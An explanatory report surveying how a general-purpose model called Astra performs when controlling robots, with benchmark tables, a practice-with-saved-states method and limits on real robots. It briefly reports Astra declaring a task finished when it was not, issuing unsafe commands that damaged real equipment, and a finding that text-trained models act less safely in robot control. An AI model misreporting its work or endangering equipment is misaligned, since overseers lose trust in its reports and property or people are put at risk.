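Demonstrations have both lowered and raised Astra's success rate. When Zhang and colleagues showed it a single demonstration from a different layout, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%, and to 12.9% when they described the demonstration in words. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra studied a task's training demonstrations in advance and wrote its own notes, reference movements and code, which raised its success on four humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. With only one example, the model may copy positions that don't fit the new scene,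 but it can compare several to see which details vary.

The same evaluation tested how to divide the work between Astra and a trained policy, π0.5. These are average success rates on RoboDojo tasks:

| Who controls the robot | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra names subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% |
| Astra alone | 15.6% |
| π0.5 proposes movements, Astra checks four at a time | 25.8% |
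| π0.5 proposes movements, Astra checks two at a time and has studied demonstrations | 54.2% |

Naming subgoals, which is close to what SayCan did, did not help here. A good plan does little good if the skills fail and the planner can't intervene. Astra was much more useful when it could change or reject a movement before the robot made it.

### Memory

RoboMME has 16 simulated memory tasks in which a robot has to count repetitions, track hidden objects or copy a movement from a video. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) kept the full episode in Astra's context and had it choose every gripper position. Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%). The highest-scoring trained system on the leaderboard scored 60.8%, and a system in which Astra planned for a trained policy scored 79.1%.

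People scored 90.5%, but they only chose skills from a list, and a program with access to the exact state carried out their choices. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra handles objects better than people do.

Two tasks accounted for 46 of the 63 failures. In one, the robot had to press a button just as a moving cube reached its target, and it often touched the button too early or pressed it too late. In the other, it had to move a cube as shown in a video. In 23 attempts, Astra declared this task finished while the gripper was still closed, but the benchmark only counts the task as a success if the gripper is open.

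### The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge

Household chores test planning better than tabletop tasks because they take longer. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) had 100 chores, up from 50 the previous year, and supplied 20,000 human demonstrations, about 1,950 hours of them. Robots had at most 1.5 times the average human time to finish a chore, down from twice the average a year earlier. The top six results in the table come from He and colleagues, whose team came second, and the last row comes from the ninth-placed team's own report.

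| Place | Team | Q-score | Full success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 3 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 4 | Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 5 | Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| 6 | XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |
| 9 | Robot Learning Collective | 0.446 | 27.3% |

The organisers tested the leading entries on hidden versions of the chores. The ninth-placed team, which won in 2025, ran its own evaluation on public versions, so its score isn't strictly comparable. Progress was still fast, as The North Star came fourth in 2025 with a Q-score of 0.12.

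The runner-up used no language-model agent during the chores. Its policy started from a pretrained model that predicts video and actions, and learned from the demonstrations. The team still used a form of skills. One network estimated whether the robot was picking up, placing, opening or closing something, and the program switched to a version of the policy tuned for that skill.

Results from two papers suggest that adding a language-model planner to a trained policy helps less when the policy is already good. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports 37 successes in 100 attempts on five of the chores with the language model Kimi K3 as planner, against 7 for π0.5 alone. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) found a much smaller gain over a stronger policy. A coordinating model that diagnosed failures and suggested corrections raised the Q-score on the public chores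 from 0.604 to 0.641. Entries with the same method names took fourth and fifth place in the official test, and the scores with and without the coordinator differed by only 0.003. The entered versions may differ from those in the paper.

Task and motion planning is also still used. He et al. describe a system in which GPT-5.5 switched between π0.5 and a task and motion planner. The system completed 43.3% of 60 attempts at six selected chores.

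### An agent that practises before the test

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ninth-placed entry, which is built around a single VLA that learned all 100 chores from demonstrations. The entry's Q-score was 0.392 overall and 0.371 on the 50 chores from 2025, up from 0.260 for the team's winning entry that year.

The team first let the VLA control the robot while another language model monitored it and had Astra take over briefly when something went wrong. They found no gain they could attribute to these interventions. On two chores that involved attaching parts, the system scored zero in all eight attempts because control returned to the VLA, which could not perform the precise step.

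They then gave Astra full control of the chores where the VLA was weak, after letting it practise on training versions of each one. Practice worked like this:

1. Astra lists the hard parts of the chore, such as a grasp or a door.
2. It saves the simulator's state just before one part, tries that part, and reads which goal conditions now hold.
3. If it keeps failing, it compares its movements with two or three human demonstrations, restores the saved state and tries again.
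4. When the part works, it writes down the exact commands and measurements.
5. It runs the whole chore from the start and writes a procedure for later copies of itself.

The model's weights never change. Each scored attempt starts from a frozen copy of the practice session, without saved states or feedback on the goal conditions.

Astra practised 27 chores, and the team used it for 14 of them. On those 14 it averaged a Q-score of 0.639, against 0.108 for the VLA. On installing smoke detectors it scored 1.0, against 0.10. The team chose chores where the VLA was weak and where Astra had either done better in trials or could hardly lower the score, so the gap is much larger than it would be on typical chores. The submission included only 106 of the 140 Astra attempts because the deadline came before the rest could be added. With all 140, the overall score would have been about 0.47 instead of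 0.446, still below sixth place.

This was trial and error without a hand-written dense reward, but Astra had a lot of help. Saved states let it repeat a hard step without redoing everything before it, as in Go-Explore. The list of goal conditions gave it partial credit, and the demonstrations showed it what success looked like. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) used a similar method on six of the harder 2025 chores. Its agents had 128 practice episodes per chore, pictures of a successful run, and written feedback from a reviewing model. They averaged a Q-score of 0.465.

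Astra has also attempted all 100 chores, once each, and completed 37. He et al. report this result from the *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* team, whose system prepared by studying the demonstrations. With one attempt per chore, the true success rate could plausibly be between 28% and 47%, which is too imprecise to rank Astra against the leading entries. The result does place a general-purpose model in the same range as policies trained for these chores. Preparation and execution took over 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per chore, or roughly $70 at the rate the evaluation uses for its own estimates.

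These systems may need better handling more than better planning. Larchenko and colleagues labelled the VLA's failures on ten chores in both years. Failures from doing steps in the wrong order fell from 13 to 7, while those from clumsy handling stayed at around 30. Astra, too, had trouble mainly with pouring, precise placement and knocking things over. In AA-Robotics-Sim, a benchmark from November 2026, no model reliably loaded a dishwasher.

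### When the world doesn't wait

Simulators pause while a model computes. RoboDojo's standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. In a simulated kitchen where time kept running, Astra watched an egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but did so about 90 seconds too late and charred the egg.

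The same team tried Astra on eight real robots without demonstrations. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, folded cloth in two of four, and failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts. Extra attempts are also less useful on a real robot, because a dropped object may break and motors overheat. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt.

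### Rewards paid for in advance

One objection is that Astra still depends on reward design. Models of this kind get their abilities from vast pretraining followed by RL, and people had to design the rewards for that RL. On this view, using a language model only removes the need to design a reward for each task.

The objection is right about where the ability comes from. With the same interface, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of attempts on RoboDojo and Astra in 22.48%, so the difference must come mostly from the models. The experiment can't separate the effect of RL from that of pretraining or size.

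But the distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants a table cleared. A shaped reward for six cups has to be written and debugged for one task, while the effort of training a general-purpose model is spread over every task it is given. The first premise of the argument for shaping, that an agent learns only from the rewards it encounters, still applies to agents that start from nothing, but Astra isn't one of them.

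A drawback of this arrangement is that the people using the robot didn't choose the rewards and can't easily inspect what the model learned from them. Anthropic reported in December 2026 that models which behaved well in text acted less safely when they controlled a simulated robot. Good behaviour in conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well when controlling a robot.

Each robot and task also still requires some work. On one pair of robot hands, Astra failed all three grasps. After a person wrote grasping scripts for it, it succeeded in three out of three. The RoboDojo tests came with descriptions of the scoring stages, and the BEHAVIOR chores came with demonstrations and exact goal conditions.

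A plain request such as "clear the table" leaves much more for the model to fill in. Astra can do some of this, since it doesn't need to be told what a cup is. But when it put groceries away in the simulated kitchen, it left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. The door was shut by the end, so checking only the final state would have missed the mistake.
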